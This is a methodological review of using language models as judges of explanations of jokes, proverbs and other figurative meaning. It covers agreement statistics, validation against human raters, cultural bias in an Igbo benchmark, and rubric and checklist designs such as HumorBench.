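# Language models as graders of explanations of jokes, emotions and figurative meaning: reliability, cultural bias and validation against human raters

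## Explanations, judges and measures of agreement

Language models can explain why a joke is funny, why someone feels hurt or what a proverb means. Researchers increasingly use a second language model, called the judge, to score these explanations. The model that wrote the explanation is called the evaluated model. The judge usually follows a rubric, which sets out the scoring criteria, and often also compares the explanation with a reference explanation written by a person. This method is cheap and fast, but its scores are useful only if they are close to those informed people would give.

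A fluent explanation of a joke can still miss why it is funny. In a cartoon from The New Yorker's weekly caption contest, two cave-dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption reads "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." The cave is the modern architecture, and the speaker, who lives in a hole, grumbles about it the way people today grumble about glass towers. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* that GPT-4 took the hole for the modern architecture instead. An explanation with that mistake can still mention the prehistoric setting and the out-of-place complaint about taste, and read just as smoothly, but it is wrong about what the speaker is complaining about, so the joke no longer works. Models make similar mistakes with puns, according to *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), an overview of computational humour.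 They sometimes miss that a joke is a pun, or name the wrong second meaning for the punning word.

### Explaining a joke and finding it funny

Humour research has long treated understanding a joke and finding it funny as separate stages. *A funny companion* (2025), a study of brain responses to jokes credited to an AI, distinguishes comprehension, in which the listener reconciles two competing interpretations, from appreciation, the emotional response that follows. An explanation concerns comprehension, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether anybody is amused.

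People disagree far more about what is funny than about what a joke means. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared pairs of machine-written jokes and agreed on the funnier one in only 31.7% of pairs. *HumorRank* (2026), which uses Llama and Qwen models to judge funniness, assumes that such preferences have no single correct label. A judge that matches people poorly on funniness might therefore still grade explanations well, and the reverse is also possible.

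Hessel and colleagues' benchmark tests matching, quality ranking and explanation separately. In matching, a model picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five candidates. In quality ranking, it picks the caption that editors or readers rated higher. In explanation, it writes out why the winning caption is funny. Working from human-written descriptions of the cartoons, GPT-4 matched 84.5% of captions correctly, compared with 94.0% for people who saw the images. It predicted the magazine editors' choices more accurately than the three people who attempted the task, by 68.2% to 64.6%, but was less accurate than people at predicting readers' favourites. Despite its better results on the editors' choices, GPT-4 was worse than people at explaining the jokes, and readers preferred the human-written explanation in 67.7% of pairs.

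### From word overlap to model judges

Before 2023, the usual automatic way to score an explanation was to count the words it shared with a reference. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both measure overlap in words and short word sequences. For the cave cartoon, the wrong explanation "The hole is the modern architecture" would score very well because it differs from a correct statement by one word, while "These people think caves are a fad", which is correct, would score badly.

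Overlap metrics often correlate poorly with human judgments of explanations, according to the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), which recommends including at least a small human evaluation. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU agreed with human votes on grammar but diverged from them on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise, and human raters approved a noticeable share of explanations with low BLEU scores. Learned metrics, which compare meanings through a trained network, did somewhat better. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) tested several on explanations of implicit hate speech. The best, BLEURT, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with human ratings of informativeness and 0.41 with ratings of clarity, which leaves most of the variation in human ratings unaccounted for.

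In the New Yorker study, GPT-3's explanations scored slightly higher than GPT-4's on BLEU (5.07 against 4.99), yet human readers preferred GPT-4's in 93.0% of pairs. GPT-3 had picked up the surface style of the reference explanations but was much worse at understanding the jokes.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using a language model as a judge and gave it its first systematic test. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. The paper tried three formats that are all still in use, in which the judge compares two answers, grades one answer alone, or grades an answer with a reference solution beside it. On pairs where neither side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With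 ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. These results did much to make model judges respectable, but they concern preferences between chatbot answers in English. The paper also tested whether GPT-4 could recognise wrong answers to ten mathematics questions, each shown in both answer orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes misled on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it first solved the problem independently and was then given its own solution as a reference, failures dropped to 3 of 20.

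At first, people graded explanations of jokes. In the New Yorker study, three crowdworkers compared each pair of explanations and the majority decided. One author had written most of the 651 human explanations, aiming them at a friend who did not get the joke. These were good, but all three crowdworkers preferred the explanation by GPT-4 (May 2023 version) for 8 of 130 cartoons, and in 3 of those 8 the human explanation contained a small inaccuracy. A reference explanation given to a judge may therefore contain errors. By 2024 researchers were also testing models as graders, and *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) compared ChatGPT with trained annotators on seven-point scales for informativeness and clarity. Researchers later compiled more reference explanations, including those that Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) wrote by hand for 600 jokes in *Comparing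 Apples to Oranges*.

Language models are routinely used as judges in 2026. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) examined 33 papers that use judges across languages. OpenAI's GPT models were the most common choice, serving as judges in 79% of the papers, and 45% of the papers relied on a single family of models. About 70% checked the judge against human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes not in the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the reliability of judges was least in doubt. Work published during 2026 uses a mixture of judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Several of these are well behind the newest models, and one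 judge's results, good or bad, may not hold for its successors or for other judges. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) lists known weaknesses of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and a readiness to accept premises embedded in the prompt, particularly in tasks such as interpreting humour. It also lists leniency, the tendency to accept or score highly what human raters reject or score low.

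### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. It is simple to understand, but it is easily inflated. If a person and a judge each accept 10 of 100 explanations and reject the rest, but only one explanation is accepted by both, they agree on that acceptance and on 81 rejections, or 82% of the items. Two raters who each accepted one explanation in ten at random would also agree 82% of the time on average.

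Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall acceptance rates but scored independently. In the example both equal 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes-or-no verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 2, a pair of scores 0 and 2 is surely a worse clash than 1 and 2. Weighted kappa adds a penalty that grows with distance:

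κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater scored i and the other scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance |i − j|, so a two-point disagreement is penalized twice as much as a one-point disagreement. Quadratic weights use the squared distance, so it is penalized four times as much. The choice of weights can change the result considerably, so a paper should state which it used.

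Weighted kappa can be high when exact agreement is low. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama judges with human annotators on ratings of humour acceptance and social sensitivity. Raw agreement was only about 45–53%, but quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. Raters who often differ slightly but seldom differ widely would be expected to produce this pattern. For ratings of whether a response stayed in character, kappa was only 0.13 to 0.19.

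Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea and copes with untidier data:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from pairing all the ratings at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when each has scored only some of the items. HumorRank uses it because its human evaluators scored only partly overlapping sets of items. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which checks a model judge of scientific hypotheses against two experts, uses alpha rather than kappa because alpha extends naturally to three raters.

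Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation between the scores is to a straight line, while Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses only their order. Neither depends on the overall level of the scores, so a judge that marked every explanation exactly one point higher than the human rater would correlate perfectly with that rater but never give the same score. This difference may be harmless when ranking the evaluated models, but it makes the judge unsuitable for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

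The mean score difference is the judge's average minus the human average, so a positive value indicates leniency. It is a weak check on its own because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade a student policy chatbot's answers on a scale from 0 to 2. On groundedness, meaning how well the retrieved documents supported an answer, the judge averaged 1.667 and the human raters 1.632. Although these averages were close, linear-weighted kappa was only 0.400. On correctness, the judge was more lenient, averaging 1.442 against the raters' 1.240, and kappa fell to 0.144. Answers about university policy are presumably easier to check than the point of a joke.

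### Human–human agreement as a yardstick

None of these measures has a natural passing mark, so researchers check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other on the same items. If two careful people using the same rubric reach a kappa of only 0.4, it makes little sense to reject a judge for failing to reach 0.8.

Agreement between human raters can vary widely from one criterion to the next, even when they score the same explanations. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) had three annotators score 50 explanations of satirical news articles from the Australian site Betoota Advocate. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the annotators' average score reflects real differences between explanations, was 0.78 for identifying the target of the satire, 0.36 for the quality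 of the explanation and −0.11 for describing the article's surface story. The judge's scores correlated significantly with the human averages on every criterion except the surface story. Because the annotators did not agree with each other on that criterion, the missing correlation cannot count against the judge. The judge was also stricter than the annotators on all six criteria, so leniency is common in judges but not universal.

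A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another, because its verdicts can be more consistent than theirs. Many papers therefore err in treating human–human agreement as a ceiling. For example, if a typical rater would accept an explanation with probability 0.6, two such raters deciding independently agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge that always accepts the explanation agrees with each of them 60% of the time.

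Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, following the same underlying probabilities, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model kept its advantage when the annotators had different thresholds, but lost it when it lacked enough of the information they were using. Missing information is the main concern with jokes and proverbs, since a judge may not know what the human raters know.

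Averaging over raters raises the attainable score further, because individual quirks partly cancel. If R₁ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is

R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

and the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect with that average is the square root of R_k. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, develops an estimate of this limit for ratings whose noise varies from item to item. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, provides figures to put into the formula. Single experts who rated the coherence of news summaries correlated at 0.559. For the average of three experts, reliability comes to 0.792 and the limit to 0.890. A judge that correlated with that average at 0.70 would look superhuman beside the 0.559 and mediocre beside the 0.890.

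It is fairer to compare a judge with a single person, whose ratings are scored against the average of the other raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports this single-rater score alongside the theoretical limit, because the score describes a typical rater and the limit an ideal predictor. The limit is itself an estimate, and in a small dataset a model can score above it through sampling noise.

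All of this assumes that the human ratings measure the right thing, which high agreement among raters does not guarantee. Narayanan shows how much can depend on the reference pool, the raters whose judgments serve as the standard. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Averaged over four criteria, scores from one judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's scores correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the group. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. The two groups had also followed different procedures, and Narayanan does not claim to know which difference between them caused the disagreement. Summaries are very different from jokes, but in both cases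 a report of a judge's correlation with humans is incomplete unless it identifies the raters.

### One judge and one linguist on Igbo culture

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which different statistics support different conclusions about the same data. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with roughly 30 million speakers. Uzor and colleagues wrote 296 questions about family, food, festivals, funerals, etiquette and proverbs, and native speakers checked them. The set contains no jokes. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version that requires a short explanation from the model.

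One item concerns the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", which affirms that people share resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. One wrong option is that everyone must receive an equal individual portion, regardless of family hierarchy. The benchmark includes this option to catch models that fall back on Western assumptions. The option illustrates a cultural frame, the background knowledge, associations and norms that a rater or model applies without stating them. It sounds sensible to someone who takes the individual as the natural unit of fairness, but an Igbo reader sees that it leaves out the family, which is the proverb's subject. If the evaluated model and the judge both apply the individualist frame, the judge may accept the wrong explanation.

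Recognising the right answer was much easier for the models than producing it. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct open explanation 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight evaluated models, scored 97.2% and 26.0%.

An expert linguist and native speaker scored the open answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria, without knowing which model had written them. The criteria were epistemic fidelity (factual and cultural accuracy), representational richness (depth and nuance), linguistic quality (grammar and fluency) and pragmatic proficiency (fit to the situation in the question). Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the answers of the other seven models, but not its own, to avoid favouritism. This left 1,238 answers that both raters had scored. "Within one point" in the table includes exact matches.

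| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Exact agreement | Within one point | Human mean | Judge mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | 0.112 | 0.276 | 59.8% | 87.5% | 0.054 | 0.574 |
| Representational richness | 0.100 | 0.240 | 59.9% | 92.2% | 0.054 | 0.510 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.833 | 0.885 | 90.9% | 97.3% | 1.494 | 1.580 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.261 | 0.883 | 22.1% | 98.1% | 0.767 | 1.560 |

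Every column is good for linguistic quality, and the judge is a usable substitute for the linguist. The 59.8% agreement on epistemic fidelity is misleading, because the linguist's mean score of 0.054 is only possible on this scale if at least 94% of the answers got a zero. A program that printed 0 every time would therefore have matched the linguist far more often than Gemini did. Gemini's weighted kappa is 0.112, barely better than the 0 that such a program would get.

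The table also shows that when the judge and the linguist disagreed on epistemic fidelity, the judge was nearly always more generous. Their scores for an answer differ by 0.527 points on average, and the judge's mean is 0.520 points higher than the linguist's. These figures would be further apart if the linguist had often given the higher score. For about one answer in eight, the judge gave the top score of two and the linguist gave zero. This leniency also changed the ranking of models. The judge ranked GPT-OSS 120B first for epistemic fidelity, with an average of 1.113. The linguist gave that model 0.074 and placed AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, ahead of it with 0.102.

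Pragmatic proficiency shows the opposite pattern, with a high rank correlation (0.883) and low exact agreement (22.1%). The judge gave a 2 to most answers that the linguist scored 1, so its scores averaged 0.79 points higher but ranked the answers in much the same order. A consistent shift like this is the easiest kind of error to correct, given a sample of human scores.

The 0.883 is also questionable. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average score for pragmatic proficiency is almost exactly half the average for linguistic quality, which suggests that the pragmatic scores mainly recorded whether an answer was readable. Many answers were unreadable, and when the question was in Igbo, roughly 30% were primarily breakdowns, such as a phrase repeated over and over. Telling a breakdown from a sentence is enough to produce a high rank correlation on a three-point scale, so the correlation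 is weak evidence that the judge can tell a fitting answer from a clumsy one.

The study used a single human rater, so it has no human–human agreement to compare with the 0.112, a limitation that Uzor and colleagues acknowledge. The annotation guidelines also told the linguist to choose the lower score when in doubt, which would widen the gap if the judge worked without that rule. The linguist gave each answer the same score for fidelity as for richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be culturally rich, which is plausible, but the linguist, who scored over a thousand answers, may also have stopped treating the two criteria separately. Either way, the top two rows of the table amount to one finding. A second linguist might well have scored more generously, but would have had to award more than ten times as many points to match the judge on epistemic fidelity.

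## Scoring a joke explanation against a reference on a scale

Loakman and colleagues gave a judge 600 jokes, each with a human-written reference explanation and a scale from 0 to 5, then compared its scores with a person's. The jokes fall into four types of 150 each. A homographic pun uses one spelling with two meanings, such as "croaked" for a way of speaking and for dying. A heterographic pun uses words that sound alike, as when someone who has swallowed food colouring feels he has "dyed a little inside". The other two types are popular jokes from Reddit, some that need only common sense and some that are topical, so the reader has to know about a particular person or event.

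Topical jokes show why a judge might need a reference. One joke suggests that Tide, a detergent brand, paid for a Super Bowl advert with sales from a new teenage snack market. In 2018, teenagers were daring each other to eat Tide's laundry pods. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the craze, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini's attributed the extra sales to teenagers being messy eaters. A judge that missed the connection to the craze could easily accept this explanation, since messy eating is a sensible reason for selling more detergent.

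### From joke to score

One of the authors wrote a reference explanation for every joke, typically in about 100 words. Three computer science students, all native English speakers, checked 200 references each, and fewer than 1% needed minor changes. Eight models then explained all 600 jokes at about the same length, producing 4,800 explanations. The models were the large and small versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, plus two reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on Llama. All eight are now well behind the newest models.

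Each explanation received one score for accuracy, which falls when it contains a mistake, and another for completeness, which falls when it leaves something out. Suppose an explanation of the food-colouring joke reads only "This is a pun on the word 'dyed'." Nothing in it is false, so it earns 5 for accuracy, but it never mentions "died", so it earns about 2 for completeness. An explanation that covers both words but adds that the food colouring was poisonous might get 5 for completeness and 3 for accuracy. Loakman and colleagues counted an explanation as good only if it scored at least 4 on both. All the models averaged lower for completeness than for accuracy.

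The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its prompt contained the joke, the reference, the explanation and descriptions of the six possible scores for one criterion. The judge had to reply with only a number. This makes the scores easy to collect, but a researcher who sees a 2 cannot tell whether the judge lowered the score for a real omission or only for wording that differed from the reference.

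### How well the judge agreed with people

An author with degrees in linguistics rated all 4,800 explanations in about 40 hours, or 30 seconds each. Two students who were not authors then rated 320 of them (an appendix gives the number as 240). The table compares the author's scores with the students' and with the judge's, using Krippendorff's alpha and Pearson's correlation (r).

| Raters compared | Explanations | Accuracy, alpha | Completeness, alpha | Accuracy, r | Completeness, r |
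|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and students | 320 | 0.574 | 0.553 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Author and judge | 4,800 | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.641 | 0.602 |

Loakman and colleagues call the students' alphas "moderate" and the judge's "substantial", although the judge's are lower. The judge's alphas are close to the students', but its correlations are well below theirs, especially for completeness. For completeness, the author's scores share 63% of their variance (the squared correlation) with the students' scores and only 36% with the judge's.

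The two statistics probably diverge because a consistent difference in strictness lowers only alpha. The students seem to have ranked the explanations much as the author did but marked them at a different level. The judge's marks were closer to the author's level, but its ranking matched the author's less closely. If that is right, the similar alphas come from very different errors, and adding or subtracting a constant would remove much of the students' disagreement with the author but would not reduce the judge's.

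The main results classify explanations as good or poor, so agreement on that classification matters too. The author and the students agreed on it 80.5% of the time. Loakman and colleagues don't report an equivalent figure for the judge.

Alphas of this size are ordinary for model judges. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two newer judges, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, scored news summaries. Their alphas with the median expert rating ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but both judges' alphas were below zero for fluency.

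### One rater, in-house references and a hand-picked judge

Because one author rated everything, the judge's agreement with humans is agreement with one person. This favors a judge that shares the author's rating habits and might penalize one closer to the average reader. If the 0.765 from the students' ratings is roughly the correlation between two single raters, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.87 with the author's accuracy scores. The judge reached 0.641, so noise in the author's ratings cannot account for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

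The references came from the same team as the ratings, and Loakman and colleagues do not say whether the same author produced both. The judge was given the team's own explanation of each joke before its scores were compared with the team's, which probably made agreement higher than it would be with outside readers. Completeness scores are particularly vulnerable to this because, under the rubric, they depend on whether an explanation covers all relevant aspects, and a judge given a reference will tend to treat the aspects in it as the relevant ones. If a joke works in two ways, the reference may mention only one. Comparing the judge directly with the two outside students would have been a useful check, but the paper does not include that comparison.

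However, references generally make judges better. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general instruction-following tasks. Without a reference, GPT-4o's scores had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.55 with human scores on two benchmarks. With a top-scoring reference and a majority vote over three runs, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.63, though some of the gain may come from the voting. The quality of the reference also matters. When the prompt included an answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges' scores shifted towards that score.

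Loakman and colleagues compared Qwen, Gemma 2, Prometheus 2 (a model built for evaluation) and a jury that combined several judges, and chose Qwen alone because itgave the closest match to the author's ratings. The published agreement is therefore the highest of several results, measured on the same ratings used to choose the judge. With 4,800 explanations, luck alone probably added little to it. A more serious problem is that this method favors the judge most like one rater, mistakes included, and a different rater might have led to a different choice. Researchers who pick a judge without such a comparison should also expect lower agreement, but how much lower is unclear because the paper gives no figures for the rejected candidates.

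To guard against bias, Loakman and colleagues excluded any judge from the same family as an evaluated model, since a judge may score related models too highly. They applied the rule by model family and not by developer, so Gemma 2 remained a candidate even though Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. They finally chose Qwen, which avoided the problem of a shared developer.

### Overlap metrics on the same explanations

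Loakman and colleagues also scored the explanations with BLEU and several other automatic metrics. METEOR matches words, as BLEU does, but gives some credit for synonyms and related forms. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of the two texts by meaning, so it should cope better with paraphrase. In the author's ratings, GPT-4o came first on both criteria and R1 8B, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, came last. But GPT-4o's BERTScore was only 0.01 higher than R1 8B's for each of the four joke types, and all the BERTScores in the paper's table lie between 0.86 and 0.89.

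| Evaluated model | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.85 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.95 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.71 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| R1 8B | 4.85 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

BERTScore values often bunch near the top of the scale, so a gap of 0.01 might still reflect a real difference. But GPT-4o and Llama 70B have identical scores on all four joke types, even though the author clearly preferred GPT-4o. BLEU is worse, since it ranks Llama 70B above GPT-4o on every type. On the non-topical jokes, both BLEU and METEOR rank Gemini Pro below R1 8B, the weakest model in the study. Gemini's explanations were among the shortest, so they had fewer words to match, but their brevity did not seem to hurt their human ratings.

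Loakman and colleagues also use the overlap scores to support their finding that some types of joke are harder to explain than others. This evidence is weak because their summary table for the four types almost exactly repeats GPT-4o's row from the detailed table, but with the two kinds of pun swapped. It is therefore unclear which kind of pun scored higher.

### When a judge replaces a human rater

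A study with several raters per explanation can test whether a judge could replace one rater or the whole panel, which the joke study could not do. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, each rated by five crowdworkers on eight criteria. One explanation is that a man with mosquito bites had probably been camping, because mosquitoes are rare indoors. None of the explanations concerns a joke. The judges received the crowdworkers' full guidelines but no reference explanation.

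The first test replaced a random human rater with a judge and recalculated alpha for the group of five. The second compared the judge's ratings with the majority vote of all five people. The table gives GPT-4o's results for five of the criteria, as reported in *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the study.

| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4o | Rank correlation with majority vote |
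|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Well written | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.611 |
| Factual | 0.399 | 0.441 | 0.688 |
| New information | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.714 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.457 |

When GPT-4o replaces one of the five human raters, it appears to do as well as a person on four of the five criteria and only slightly worse on the fifth. This test is lenient because the judge belongs to only four of the ten pairs of raters, so agreement among the four remaining people can keep alpha up even when the judge is poor. For example, adding a weaker judge, Gemma 2 27B, lowered alpha for unnecessary information only from 0.433 to 0.336, although its ratings had a rank correlation of just 0.191 with the majority vote, which makes it nearly useless for that criterion.

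Brassard and colleagues then tested whether adding a judge to a smaller panel would bring its majority vote closer to that of the original five raters. Two people and a judge reached a correlation of 0.83 with the five-person vote, and three people reached 0.89. Adding a judge to three people slightly lowered the correlation. The comparison favours people, because the third person's ratings had helped to determine the five-person vote and the judge's had not. Even so, adding a judge to two people raised the correlation by only about 0.02. They advise against replacing human raters completely and suggest using judges during development and people for the final evaluation.

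These results also involve some selection, because Brassard and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one whose ratings correlated best with the majority vote, much as Loakman and colleagues chose their judge. For most models, the best prompt was a word-for-word copy of the guidelines for human raters.

Brassard's thesis tests more directly whether model judges notice faults. Brassard altered one quality of an explanation at a time, for example by negating its facts, and kept the pairs of original and altered explanations for which human raters had changed their rating of that quality. GPT-4 changed its factuality rating in only 61% of the pairs with altered facts, even though the explanations were plain statements about candles or smoke, with no joke to interpret.

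The thesis also reports a failed attempt to make GPT-4o rate more like particular people. Crowdworkers differed in strictness, with average overall ratings from 2.66 to 3.72 stars, so Brassard put up to 200 examples of one worker's ratings in the prompt. Large numbers of examples made the judge far more lenient than the worker. The worker gave one star to an explanation that ended with "Not cleaning causes dirty house. Work is used for dirty house." After 200 of that worker's examples, the judge gave it five. Choosing a judge that already resembles a rater, as Loakman and colleagues did, seems safer than trying to make it resemble one with examples.

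### Changes in wording and scale

A good judge should give an explanation the same score when only the phrasing of the instructions changes. Brassard tested GPT-3.5 with six variations on a basic prompt, and on average 11.8% of its ratings changed. For overall quality, the criterion closest to the scales in the joke study, 31.1% changed. Moving the instructions after the explanation and repeating them with each example changed 45.8% of the overall-quality ratings. Adding three meaningless criteria, including whether the explanation contained "quibberfluff", changed 16.2%.

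Judges newer than GPT-3.5 still have this weakness to some degree. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. On news summaries, GPT-4o Mini gave the same score in 90.1% of cases when given the original prompt twice, but in only 65.2% when the numbers were reversed. GPT-5.4 did much better after the reversal, at 81.9%, though it repeated its score only 86.2% of the time when the prompt was unchanged. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result depend less on the numbering but requires a second run.

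In the joke study, the human rubric listed the scores from 5 down to 0, while the judge's prompt listed them from 0 up to 5 to match Prometheus's training format. Li, Dou and colleagues found that a similar change in order altered 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores and 26–34% of those from Qwen3-32B, a later relative of the joke judge. Neither model's rank correlation with human scores got worse, so the mismatch probably changed many individual scores in the joke study but had little effect on overall agreement. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also found that the order of criteria affects scores when a prompt contains several. Loakman and colleagues avoided this effect by asking about accuracy and completeness separately.

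Their choice of a 0–5 scale also looks sensible. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was highest on the 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. Those figures pool easy and hard tasks. For open-ended chatbot answers, the 0–5 scale reached only 0.517, and the 0–10 scale did slightly better.

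Scores on a short scale can also cluster near the top. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gemini 3 Flash scored explanations of satirical news from 1 to 5 without a reference. Two GPT-5.6 models averaged between 4.91 and 5.00 for explanation quality, so the scores barely distinguish them. Their explanations may have been nearly perfect, or the judge may have missed their faults. The human check does not show which, because it covered only explanations from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

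## Checking a joke explanation for required elements

Because a single score does not show what an explanation got wrong, some researchers replace the scale with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements that the judge checks separately. Checklists are now common enough that the software library *AutoChecklist* (2026) includes ten ready-made versions of published methods.

Single scores can also vary from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the most consistent of 12 judges gave a chatbot answer their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

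### From a scale to a checklist

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to turn a scale into a checklist. People first divide a broad quality such as fluency into parts such as grammar and formatting, then write yes-or-no questions for each part, such as "Is every word spelled correctly?" GPT-4o adds more questions and filters out those that repeat others or stray from the quality being measured. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

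Model judges agreed with each other much more when they used the checklist. When 12 judges scored news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 with a rating scale and 0.48 with the checklist. Agreement with people improved less evenly. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but that of Mistral-Large, the best judge, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. Much of the benefit was therefore closer agreement among judges, which could also result from shared mistakes.

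Checklists don't always improve grading. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote for general instructions. Eight judges used them, but only where a judge's repeated verdicts varied. This selective use significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared two answers. It made no significant difference in any of the 48 when judges scored one answer at a time, as they do with joke explanations.

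None of these tests involved jokes, which need a different kind of checklist. General questions about clarity and relevance would not catch the mistake in the cave cartoon, where a clear explanation mistook the hole for the modern architecture. The checklist has to state the point of each joke, so someone who understands the joke has to write it.

### The required elements in HumorBench

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, wrote such checklists for about 300 captioned cartoons, most of which had done well in the New Yorker's caption contest or came from the Cartoonstock archive. In their benchmark, HumorBench, the evaluated model receives the caption and a written description of the cartoon, and must explain the joke in under 200 words. Each joke has one to three required elements, short statements that any correct explanation must cover.

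In one cartoon, a man in a suit gives a speech at a podium in a forest while animals look on. The caption reads "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation must mention both the cliché of calling politicians weasels and the pun on "weasel" as an animal and an insult. One that covers the pun almost covers the cliché too, so a single insight may be enough to pass both checks.

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the description, the caption, the explanation and one element. It gives a short reason and then a pass or a fail. A model's score is the share of elements its explanations cover, so an explanation can earn partial credit. Narad and colleagues limited each element to a single idea, because with two ideas the judge would have no clear rule for grading an explanation that covered only one.

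HumorBench instructs its judge to accept paraphrases and not to penalize extra details, so the benchmark measures completeness but not accuracy. Loakman and colleagues scored the two separately. For example, an explanation that covers both meanings of "weasel" could pass both elements even if it wrongly adds that the speaker is a famous senator.

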